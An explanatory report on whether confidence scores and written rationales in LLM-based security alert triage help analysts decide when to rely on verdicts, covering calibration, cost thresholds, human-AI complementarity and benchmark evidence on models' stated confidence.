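# Confidence scores and written rationales in AI security verdicts: do they help analysts judge when to rely on them?

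## What an AI triage verdict shows an analyst, and what it means to rely on it well

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's systems and investigates signs of attack. Detection software raises an alert when activity on those systems matches a pattern of suspicious behaviour. Employees add to the queue of alerts by reporting suspicious emails. Every alert then needs a first review, called triage, which ends in closing it or escalating it for deeper investigation.

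*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes analysts who process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. Often the detection rule matched correctly but the activity was legitimate, which only a check of the local context can show. An unnecessary escalation takes analysts' time, while a wrongly closed alert may get no further review, allowing the attack to continue unseen.

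Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, now do part of this work. The model usually runs as an agent, so it can search logs, look up addresses in databases of known threats, and choose its next search based on the results. It then returns a verdict, a label that is usually benign or malicious. The verdict often comes with a confidence value and a rationale, the written justification that the analyst sees. Neither is much use unless it helps the analyst tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

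### One reported email, from inbox to analyst

Microsoft offers a Phishing Triage Agent in Defender, its security suite. When an employee reports a suspicious message in Outlook, Defender creates an alert that starts the agent. The agent checks the email's text for suspicious patterns. It opens attachments and links in a safe environment, reviews screenshots of what appears, and searches threat intelligence and the organization's security data for related signals. Then it classifies the report.

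If the agent finds the email harmless, it labels the alert a false positive and resolves it. If it finds the email malicious, it labels the alert a true positive and leaves the incident open for an analyst. A "false positive" verdict means that the alert was a false alarm, so the verdict itself can be correct. Because research papers also use "false positive" for a classifier's own mistakes, "benign" and "malicious" are clearer terms for the verdicts.

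When an analyst opens the incident, a side panel shows a card with the verdict and the main incriminating evidence. One more click opens a graph of the steps that led to the classification, and the analyst can change the label. Microsoft has since extended the agent, with the same kind of card, to some identity and cloud alerts. Microsoft's written description of the card mentions the verdict, explanation, evidence and graph, but no confidence number.

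Google and CrowdStrike both show analysts a confidence rating and an explanation alongside the verdict. Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* is the manual page for an agent that investigates alerts in Google Security Operations, in about 60 seconds on average. The top of the agent's results panel shows a disposition (true or false positive), a confidence level and a summary of how Gemini, Google's language model, reached its conclusion. The panel also has a timeline of the investigation and suggested next steps. CrowdStrike's product page, *Charlotte AI*, lists a verdict, a confidence score, a recommendation and an explanation of the reasoning.

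An analyst cannot learn from either page how often verdicts at a given confidence turn out to be right. Google's post about its agent also gives no false-positive rates, according to TechInformed's trade-press report *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*. CrowdStrike advertises an accuracy above 98%, which it defines as the share of its agent's triage decisions that match those of its own expert team. That figure measures correctness only as far as the experts were right. It is also a single average, so an analyst cannot use it to decide which verdicts to doubt.

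In research systems the model's answer tends to be a small structured record. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, placed language models at the end of a simulated detection system. The model received an alert, up to 25 of the events behind it and background on the people and machines involved. It answered with a verdict, a confidence and the identifiers of the events it relied on. With a short summary added, such an answer for the reported email might contain the following (the content is invented):

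| Part of the answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Verdict | malicious |
| Confidence | 0.9 |
| Cited events | the delivery record of the email; the record of the page behind its link |
| Summary | The link leads to an imitation of the company's login page. The sender's domain is two days old. |

The analyst can check the cited events and the summary, for example by confirming that the delivery record exists and that the domain is two days old. Tsegai and colleagues say they use language models in triage because the system can state a rationale in plain language that an analyst can inspect and override. The summary may also express confidence in words (verbal certainty), as in "All indicators point to phishing," and this may not match the confidence score beside it.

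Software also uses the confidence value. In the example workflow in Google's *Agentic Automation*, an alert with a false-positive verdict closes automatically if confidence is high and goes to an analyst if it is low or medium. Canale let a "benign" verdict close an alert at a confidence of 0.7 or more. A stricter policy required a confidence of at least 0.9 and an alert risk score, computed at an earlier stage of the system, below 0.9. Under rules like these, the confidence value determines which verdicts a person reviews, and whoever set the threshold has already chosen to rely on the model for the rest.

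### What the number may refer to

A field named "confidence" can hold at least four different quantities: the probability that the alert is malicious, the probability that the verdict is right, the strength of the evidence, or the severity of the threat.

The probability that an email is malicious equals the probability that the verdict is right only when the verdict is malicious; when the verdict is benign, the two add up to 100%. If an email has a 10% chance of being malicious, a benign verdict has a 90% chance of being right. An analyst who sees "benign, 0.9" and reads 0.9 as the chance of an attack would mistake a probably harmless email for a probable attack. Canale's closing rule makes sense only if the number is the probability that the verdict is right.

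Strength of evidence is different from both. Tsegai and colleagues tested their agents on 1,247 alerts, of which 1,022 were benign. Someone who labelled them all benign without opening any would be right 82% of the time. If nothing else is known about an alert from that set, 0.82 is therefore a fair probability that "benign" is right, even though it rests on no evidence about that alert. An analyst who took 0.82 as a measure of evidence would suppose that the agent had examined the alert and found something reassuring.

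Severity is the harm that would follow if the threat were real. The possible theft of an administrator's password is severe even at a probability of 20%, whereas a clumsy mass-mailed scam can be certainly malicious but do little harm. The products keep severity separate from confidence, at least in their data. Google's *REST Resource*, its technical reference for stored investigation records, has separate fields for the verdict, a confidence score from 1 to 100, a confidence level and a severity. CrowdStrike lists a priority level beside the true-or-false-positive classification. Google's wording is less precise than its data fields. It asks analysts for feedback on the "severity verdict", although the result on screen is a disposition. Its technical reference also defines the score as the confidence score "of the investigation", although an investigation, unlike a verdict, cannot be true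 or false.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for a number between 0 and 1, which it writes the same way it writes the rest of its answer. This is called stated confidence, and nothing in the procedure ties it to how often the model has been right before. Canale fine-tuned a small model (trained it further) on example answers that all gave a confidence of 0.9, and every fine-tuned version then wrote 0.9 on every alert.

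A confidence score can also come from the model's token probabilities. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and computes a probability for each candidate token before picking one. If "benign" has a probability of 0.8 at the point where the verdict belongs and "malicious" has 0.2, the confidence score can be 0.8. Canale recommends this method, with a correction fitted on alerts kept out of training, but did not test it. However, many models write out their reasoning before the verdict. The token probability then measures how well the verdict follows from that reasoning, which may itself be wrong.

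The remaining source of a confidence score is agreement between repeated runs. The model triages the same alert several times, and the confidence is the share of runs that return the most common verdict, so four out of five gives 0.8. One approach that Tsegai and colleagues tested runs several independent investigations and adopts the majority decision, and its votes could be counted this way. The method requires several investigations per alert and some randomness between them. When Canale repeated a triage run with the model's randomness setting at zero, all 169 alerts received the same verdict as before, so measuring agreement would have given every verdict full confidence, including the wrong ones.

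These methods can give different values for the same verdict. Google publishes the range of its score but not the method behind it, and CrowdStrike's product page gives neither.

### Calibration and discrimination

The usefulness of a confidence score depends on its calibration and discrimination, however the score was produced. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the verdicts are right, so that 90% of the verdicts given at 90% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right verdicts from wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence level.

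The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts verdicts into groups of similar confidence, takes the distance between the average confidence and the share of right verdicts in each group, and averages those distances, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |share right in group g − average confidence in group g|

Here n_g is the number of verdicts in group g and N is the total. The Brier score works verdict by verdict. It takes the confidence c, subtracts 1 if the verdict was right or 0 if it was wrong, squares the result and averages over all verdicts:

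Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (c − outcome)²

Lower is better for both. A model that always gives a confidence of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 no matter how often it is right, so 0.25 is a useful reference point.

Ten verdicts that each have a confidence of 0.9 form a single group for measuring calibration. If six of them are right, the calibration gap is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Each right verdict adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum, and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The sum is 0.06 + 3.24 = 3.30, and dividing it by ten gives a Brier score of 0.33.

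If the model instead gives all ten verdicts a confidence score of 0.6, and six are right, calibration is perfect and the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But the analyst is no better off, because the four wrong verdicts have the same score as the six right ones.

| Confidence on ten verdicts, six right | ECE | Brier score | Separates right from wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all | 0.30 | 0.33 | no |
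| 0.6 on all | 0 | 0.24 | no |
| 0.95 on the six right, 0.85 on the four wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | completely |

The last row has the worst calibration in the table, because its verdicts with a confidence of 0.85 are always wrong. Yet an analyst who knew to check every verdict below 0.9 would find all four errors without checking any correct ones. A common measure of this discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly drawn right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 1 for the last row and 0.5, no better than a coin toss, for the two constant scores.

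Poor calibration is also easier to repair than a constant score. With enough past cases whose true answer is known, a team can work out how often verdicts scored 0.85 were correct and display that rate instead. Relabelling a constant score doesn't help analysts tell verdicts apart, because every verdict still gets the same label. Canale's fine-tuned models gave 0.9 on every answer, so the stricter policy's confidence threshold filtered out no benign verdicts.

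### Accepting and rejecting verdicts

An analyst relies on a verdict by accepting it, that is, by making the final decision that the verdict proposes. Since the verdict can be right or wrong, there are four outcomes:

| | The analyst accepts it | The analyst rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict is right | appropriate reliance | underreliance |
| The verdict is wrong | overreliance | appropriate reliance |

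An analyst who over-relies on a wrong benign verdict misses an attack, and one who over-relies on a wrong malicious verdict responds to a threat that doesn't exist. Underreliance wastes the agent's correct work and can lead the analyst to make a wrong decision when the agent was right. Measuring overreliance and underreliance requires knowing the true answer for each case and counting the agent's correct verdicts separately from its wrong ones.

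An analyst who gives the agent six out of seven on a trust questionnaire is describing an attitude to the whole system. The rating doesn't show whether the analyst doubts the right cases or acts on those doubts. Vendors nevertheless treat trust as a goal. Microsoft writes that its explanations let analysts "build trust in the agent's output" and spend their time on decisions instead of repeating manual steps, although those steps are also how an analyst would discover that a verdict is wrong.

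Overall agreement has the same defect, although it looks more objective. Suppose an agent returns 100 verdicts and 80 are right. Analyst A accepts the 80 right verdicts and rejects the 20 wrong ones. Analyst B rejects every fifth verdict, whether or not it is right, and so accepts 64 right verdicts and 16 wrong ones. Both analysts agree with the agent 80 times, but A makes 100 correct decisions and B makes only 68, by accepting 64 right verdicts and rejecting 4 wrong ones. B would have made 80 correct decisions by accepting every verdict unread. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which reports a trial of Microsoft's product, avoids this problem by counting analysts' agreement with right and wrong verdicts separately.

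The hopeful expectation is that confidence values and rationales help analysts choose what to check. An analyst who sees a low number would check the logs, and one who sees that a rationale depends on one weak fact would check that fact. Analysts should then accept fewer wrong verdicts and at least as many right ones. The sceptical expectation is that confidence values and rationales persuade analysts to accept more verdicts, whether right or wrong, because a model can write a fluent rationale and a high number for a wrong verdict as easily as for a right one. When most verdicts are right, overall agreement can rise in either case, so only the number of wrong verdicts accepted can show which expectation holds.

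## What a confidence score and a rationale must do to improve decisions

The confidence an analyst should require before acting on a verdict depends on how harmful a missed attack (closing a malicious alert) is compared with a false alarm (escalating a benign one).

### The escalation threshold

Let p be the probability that an alert is malicious, C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a missed attack (a false negative). Closing the alert does harm only if it is malicious, so the expected cost of closing is p × C_FN. The expected cost of escalating is (1 − p) × C_FP. Escalating is at least as cheap when

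(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

and solving for p gives the threshold t*:

p ≥ t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general form of this rule for any classifier whose mistakes are not equally harmful. If both mistakes are equally harmful, t* is 0.5 and the analyst should follow the more probable label. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, t* is 1/11, or about 0.091.

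An alert with the verdict "benign, 90% confident" has a 10% chance of being malicious, which is above the 9.1% threshold, so the analyst should escalate it even though the verdict is probably right. Among 100 such alerts, ten are attacks. Closing all of them leads to a loss of 10 × 10 = 100 units, while escalating all of them leads to a loss of 90. Elkan gives the similar example of a bank that refuses a large card payment although the payment is most likely legitimate.

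The formula also gives the range of cost ratios that justifies a given cutoff. Closing benign verdicts at confidence c or higher means accepting a risk of 1 − c at the cutoff, which is justified only if C_FN / C_FP is less than c / (1 − c).

| Confidence at which the rule closes a benign verdict | A miss must cost less than |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.3 false alarms |
| 0.9 | 9 false alarms |
| 0.95 | 19 false alarms |
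| 0.99 | 99 false alarms |

Under one policy, Canale's simulated system closed alerts at a confidence score of 0.7. That cutoff suits only a team that would rather miss an attack than investigate three false alarms. The stricter cutoff of 0.9 is still too low for a team that considers one missed attack as bad as investigating ten false alarms.

These limits hold only if the score is calibrated. If verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 are right 80% of the time, the limit for closing them falls from nine false alarms to four. A score calibrated on one set of alerts may also be miscalibrated on another, because the probability that an alert is malicious depends on how common attacks are. About 18% of the alerts in Tsegai and colleagues' test set were malicious. Suppose a team calibrates a score on such a set and then uses it on a live queue where 1% of alerts are malicious, and that attacks and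 harmless activity otherwise look the same in both. An alert with a 10% chance of being malicious in the test set then has about a 0.5% chance in the live queue, by a theorem of Elkan's, so the right decision changes from escalating to closing.

The costs must be estimated as carefully as the probability. Elkan notes that they can differ from case to case, so a SOC has reason to set a lower threshold for an administrator's account than for a test machine. He also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. Investigating a real attack takes time too, so the cost of a miss should be how much more is lost than if the attack had been caught. If an investigation costs one unit and an undetected attack ten, and catching the attack prevents all the damage, the extra loss is nine and t* is 0.1. With this correction, the "benign, 90%" alert falls exactly on the threshold.

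An analyst who follows the rule perfectly will still close some alerts that are real attacks. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) therefore object to judging reliance by whether each verdict turned out right. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, in which accepting a verdict is appropriate if the AI was expected to do better than the person. This is fairer to an analyst who closes an alert with a 2% risk that turns out to be an attack. But those expectations have to be based on records of past verdicts and their outcomes, so it is still necessary to count the wrong verdicts that analysts accept.

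### A simulation of three alert displays

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (January 2026), Chowdhury and Tanvir applied the threshold to simulated triage. They used the test portion of UNSW-NB15, a public benchmark of network traffic records labeled benign or malicious, and treated each record as one alert. They estimated the probability that a record was malicious with two conventional classifiers rather than language models. Logistic regression computes this probability from a weighted sum of the record's features, and a random forest combines many decision trees.

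The simulation compared three displays. The baseline showed only a label, and the simulated analyst escalated at a probability of 0.5 or more. The "misaligned" display showed the uncalibrated probability, and the analyst escalated only at 0.7 or more. The "aligned" display showed a calibrated probability, an uncertainty level and a recommendation based on the relative harm of misses and false alarms. The analyst then escalated at 0.091 or more, because Chowdhury and Tanvir treated one miss as being as bad as ten false alarms.

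| Classifier | Display | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

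Compared with the baseline, the aligned display cut the total cost by 83% with logistic regression and by 93% with the random forest. Chowdhury and Tanvir report that it also did best when they varied the cost ratio between 5:1 and 20:1.

No analyst saw these displays. Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed a fixed threshold for each, and they describe 0.7 as typical of cautious SOC practice without measuring that practice. With logistic regression, the misaligned display led to 8,797 more misses than the baseline, but raising a threshold on the same scores can only add misses. With the random forest, it led to only 109 more misses and a slightly lower total cost than the baseline, which weakens the paper's general claim that misaligned displays do harm.

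The aligned display changed the calibration and the threshold together, so it is also hard to tell which produced the gain. Its uncertainty level had no effect on the results, because the safety rule escalated alerts with a calibrated probability between 0.45 and 0.55, and these were already above the escalation threshold of 0.091. The paper doesn't give the number of benign records, so a reader cannot compare the aligned display with escalating everything, which would miss nothing and add one unit of loss per benign record.

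The simulation therefore supports the threshold calculation, in which escalating at a low probability reduces losses when misses do serious harm. Testing whether analysts would follow such a recommendation requires human participants. Chowdhury and Tanvir designed a study of this with 25 students and 15 practitioners, but left it to future work.

### When an analyst and a model do better together

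Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) note in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that if a decision depends only on a calibrated score, the best possible policy is a threshold on that score. Software can apply that threshold without an analyst. An analyst can improve on it only by knowing something the score doesn't already reflect, for example that the IT department is moving servers tonight.

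Analysts and the model together should make better decisions than either does alone, a standard researchers call complementarity. It isn't enough for analysts to do better with the model than without it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can pass this easier test by always following an AI that is more accurate than they are, which raises the question of why they are involved.

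Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 alerts and an analyst working alone would be right on 75. The analyst has time to investigate 40 alerts and accepts the model's verdict on the other 60. If the model gives low confidence to 40 verdicts that include all 20 of its errors, and the analyst investigates those 40 and gets 30 right, together they get 60 + 30 = 90 right. If the scores are uninformative, the 40 investigated alerts are in effect a random sample. The model would have been right on about 32 of them, but the analyst is right on 30, so together they get about 48 + 30 = 78 right, fewer than the model alone.

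Even an informative confidence score doesn't improve decisions if the analyst makes the same mistakes as the model. If the analyst reads the same logs as the model and reaches the same conclusions on all 40 low-confidence alerts, the team stays at 80. The team can therefore improve only if the score is lower where the model errs and the analyst is often right on those alerts.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, worked out the conditions under which people decide better with a less accurate AI whose confidence separates its right and wrong answers well than with a more accurate AI whose confidence does not. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) examines how human and model errors coincide. It derives strict conditions for people and models together to outperform either alone, and finds that current models don't naturally meet them on a range of forecasting benchmarks.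 Prompting the models to make different errors from people had limited effect. Triage differs from forecasting, but analysts and models that rely on the same logs have an obvious reason to make the same mistakes.

AI advice can make an analyst's judgment worse if it repeats evidence the analyst has already counted. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the benefit of AI advice as the value of the information it adds to what the person already knows, minus a penalty for using the advice badly. They study one kind of misuse, correlation neglect, in which a person treats the advice as independent although it partly rests on evidence they have already counted. Suppose 10% of reported emails are malicious, and a two-day-old sender domain is nine times as common among malicious emails as among benign ones. Seeing such a domain raises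 the odds that an email is malicious from 1:9 to 1:1, or 50%. If the analyst then treats a model's warning based on the same domain as new evidence, they multiply the odds by nine again and arrive at 90% instead of 50%.

In Amin and colleagues' model, advice helps even imperfect users when the person's knowledge and the AI's overlap little. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one improves them. With heavy overlap, the best arrangement is always the person alone or the AI alone.

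Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that even a perfectly calibrated score, one that is right on average, can mislead a rational person who combines it with their own judgement. The invented numbers below show how this can happen.

| | Alerts scored 5% malicious | Alerts scored 15% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst is uneasy | 40 of 200 malicious (20%) | 32 of 400 malicious (8%) |
| Analyst is at ease | 10 of 800 malicious (1%) | 118 of 600 malicious (20%) |
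| All alerts | 50 of 1,000 malicious (5%) | 150 of 1,000 malicious (15%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated, and the analyst's unease is also informative, since 12% of the alerts that cause it are malicious, compared with 9% of the rest. But with an escalation threshold of 9.1%, an uneasy analyst should escalate the alerts scored 5% and close those scored 15%. An analyst who sensibly treats a higher score as a sign of more danger would not do that. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the score separately for each level of the person's own confidence. In a card-game experiment with 703 people, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) found that this correction led to better decisions.

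Simple rules for combining the two judgements don't avoid the problem either. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied rules that turn two or more calibrated probabilities into one yes-or-no answer, such as averaging them or following whoever is most confident. They proved that every such rule will sometimes do worse than the least accurate participant, unless it essentially always follows the same participant. It can safely make an exception only when another participant is completely certain, and 95% is not enough. The proof shows only that these rules can fail, so averaging may still work well in a particular SOC. To check, the team needs records of who was right when the analyst and the model disagreed.

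Such records are hard to collect during triage. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that when the odds of an attack rise with both the AI's confidence and the person's, the best policy is to compare the AI's score with a threshold that depends on the person's confidence. The paper also gives a method for learning those thresholds from experience, but the method assumes that the person sees the true outcome after every decision. An analyst who closes an alert often never learns whether it was an attack, so a SOC would have to reinvestigate a sample of closed alerts to supply the missing outcomes.

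### What a rationale has to make easier

A confidence score can direct an analyst to a doubtful verdict, but the analyst still has to find out whether the verdict is wrong. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In their main example, an AI says whether a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze to check a "yes". If the AI draws its route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall.

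Many explanations offer no such check. Fok and Weld contrast two explanations that highlight text. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source stating that Einstein was born in Ulm lets a reader verify where he was born. Highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't let a reader verify that the review is favourable, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Fok and Weld call this kind of error "plausible but wrong". A verdict can also be right although its explanation is faulty, and a person who spots the fault may then reject the verdict.

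Fok and Weld compared 29 results from published experiments. In the five where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In three others, the team also outperformed both, but it did as well when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The remaining 21 showed no joint gain. The pattern fits their theory, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification themselves, after the results had been published.

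Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe the same problem as a choice between accepting the AI's answer, doing the task oneself and checking the answer with the help of its explanation. People weigh the effort of each option against its likely benefit. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have no new reason to check. On this account, explanations should reduce overreliance most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in maze experiments.

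For triage, their account can be put into a formula that they do not themselves use. A check is worthwhile if

k < q × d × L

where k is the cost of the check, q the probability that the verdict is wrong, d the probability that the check exposes the error, and L the loss from acting on a wrong verdict. A good confidence score gives the analyst q. A good rationale lowers k without lowering d too far.

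Suppose a benign verdict has a 5% chance of being wrong, a false alarm wastes 30 minutes of work, and a miss is ten times as bad, so L is 300 minutes. The threshold rule favours closing the alert over escalating it. An investigation certain to expose any error would save 15 minutes on average but take 30. But a two-minute check that exposes 80% of errors would save 0.05 × 0.8 × 300 = 12 minutes on average, so it is well worth doing.

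Suppose the alert concerns an employee's login from an unfamiliar country, and the rationale is "The activity is consistent with normal user behaviour, and there are no signs of compromise." It points to no record that the analyst could open, so the analyst must either repeat the investigation or accept the verdict, just as they would without a rationale. The wording can only affect how willing they are to accept it.

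A rationale could instead cite a travel booking and the two log lines in which the employee confirmed the login on a registered phone. The analyst can check those three records in two minutes. If the booking is for someone else or the log lines don't exist, the analyst knows the rationale is faulty, though the verdict may still be right.

Accurate citations can also be weak evidence. If an attacker took over the session after the employee logged in, the booking and both log lines would be genuine, but the benign verdict would still be wrong. If checking the citations exposes only one error in twenty, the expected saving falls to 0.05 × 0.05 × 300 = 0.75 minutes, less than the two minutes the check takes. Citations are therefore useful only if the cited records would look different if there had been an attack.

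Benign verdicts are harder to check from a rationale than malicious ones. Fok and Weld observe that even a maze solution can be checked in only one direction, since a valid path proves that a route exists but an invalid one doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, a screenshot of a fake login page can establish that an email is malicious, but a few harmless log lines can't establish that no other line shows an attack. A benign verdict is easier to check when the evidence explains the specific activity, such as an approved change request for the same machine and hour. Without such evidence, the citations in a rationale make false alarms easier to detect than missed attacks, although missed attacks do more harm.

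Written rationales have uses beyond individual decisions. Fok and Weld, who restrict their argument to such decisions, list model debugging, regulatory audit and learning about the task. In a SOC, a rationale can also accompany an escalated alert so that the next analyst doesn't have to start from nothing, and a trainee can learn from it which records to consult. These are good reasons to store a rationale, but different uses have different requirements. An auditor who wants to know why the agent closed an alert needs a faithful account of what produced the verdict, whereas Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single triage decision. In a hand-over, an unchecked claim can mislead the next analyst as easily as the first analyst.

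Fok and Weld also allow for cases where an AI outperforms people but regulations require human judgement. In those cases, an explanation can bring the team closer to the AI's accuracy just by making people more willing to accept its answers. The same could be true in a SOC whose agent is more accurate than its analysts, but the gain would come from analysts overruling the agent less often, and they would be no better at noticing when it is wrong.

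## How well language models state their own confidence in general tests

A confidence score can help an analyst choose which verdicts to check only if wrong verdicts get lower scores than right ones. Researchers have mostly tested this on trivia, mathematics and reading questions, which have known answers, so a program can grade thousands of replies. Some models state their confidence about as well as a careful person does, while others give nearly the same score every time.

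### Asking for a number

Tests usually add an instruction to each question asking the model to state its confidence. The instruction in *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks for an answer from A to D and a whole number from 0 to 100 for the probability that the answer is correct. It defines 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. A program then compares each number with whether the answer was right. Some models refuse certain questions, and leaving those out would make a model that refuses the hard ones look better than it is, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence.

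*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) summarises the early work. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked models whether an answer was true and used the probability of the word "true" as the confidence score. Lin and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict how often its answers would be right. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that, for models trained on human preferences, the confidence scores the models wrote were better calibrated than their token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that the written scores were too high.

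### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench has 200 multiple-choice questions, kept private so that they don't end up in training data. Fifty ask the model to picture a physical scene, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Fifty are calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer. Fifty ask for an exact word from a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The last fifty ask for details that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

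ffrench-Constant and colleagues put the questions three times to each of 15 frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A human volunteer also answered them once, with internet access and one minute per question. The table gives some of the results. Its last column is a calculation added here for comparison: a model that is right with frequency a, and always states a as its confidence, has a Brier score of a × (1 − a).

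| | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if confidence were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

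The best models' confidence scores are informative. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range, and it was right more often when its stated confidence was higher. Its Brier score (lower is better) was little more than half of what it would have been if the model had given the same confidence for every answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by contrast, would have scored much better if it had stated a confidence of 55 every time.

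ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated, and they give first place to Claude Opus 4.6. The two models tie at 0.103, however, and only further decimals separate them, which is far less than the variation between runs. Two models from lower in the ranking make the same point better. GPT-5 with low reasoning effort and Claude Opus 4.5 were right about equally often (74.9% and 74.5%), but their calibration errors were 0.078 and 0.141.

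Five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than 0.1875, the score for random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%. Random guessing is useless, but it scores quite well because the guesses are usually wrong and the stated confidence is low. A model can therefore score worse and still give informative confidence scores. Claude Opus 4.1 was one of the five, but its confidence was more informative than giving the same number for every answer.

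The mixture of questions probably makes it easier to separate right answers from wrong ones than it would be in triage. A model can do much of this by stating high confidence on calculations, which it is good at, and low confidence on questions about kiosks, where it can only guess. The alerts in a queue look much more alike. The models also tended to state 25% confidence on the unknowable questions although they guessed right far more often than that, so some of the calibration errors were underconfidence.

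### Scores that cluster near the maximum

Small models do much worse. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked 524 trivia questions of seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions. On average, the models stated a confidence of 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers, but five of them answered only 59% to 76% of the questions correctly.

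AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, so the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance. But for every model, about 95% or more of the wrong answers had a confidence of at least 50%, so sending answers below 50% to a person would have caught at most about one error in twenty. Cacioli used one short prompt and always took the model's most probable output, so other prompts might produce more varied scores.

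Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, show the same clustering. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, collected ten replies per question from three small reasoning models on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the replies had a stated confidence below 0.5, and confidence was high for wrong answers too. On eight mathematics benchmarks, the confidence scores of one of these models, Qwen3-8B, were poorly calibrated (ECE 0.34) but still partly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.72).

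Overconfidence also depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested nine models on three sets of factual questions. On the easiest set, GPT-4o was right 90% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07. On the hardest, it was right 35% of the time, with an ECE of 0.45. Good calibration on easy questions is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on hard ones.

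### Why the numbers come out too high

One proposed cause of the clustering is imitation. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and people may tend to choose high, round percentages when they state their confidence in an answer. A model that learned this pattern would write 95% because such numbers often follow answers, whether or not the answer is right. This explanation remains a conjecture, and other causes fit the clustering equally well.

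Preference training, which adjusts a model towards the answers that human raters prefer, could have a similar effect. If raters like answers that sound sure and cannot always spot the wrong ones, training rewards sounding sure whether or not the answer is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes overconfidence to this stage, and some of its own figures are consistent with that. The instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B stated an average confidence of about 88%, compared with 67% or less for the base versions. The tuned version of Mistral-7B averaged 63%, which was no higher than some results for its base version. The comparison covers instruction tuning as a whole, so it cannot isolate the effect of raters' preferences.

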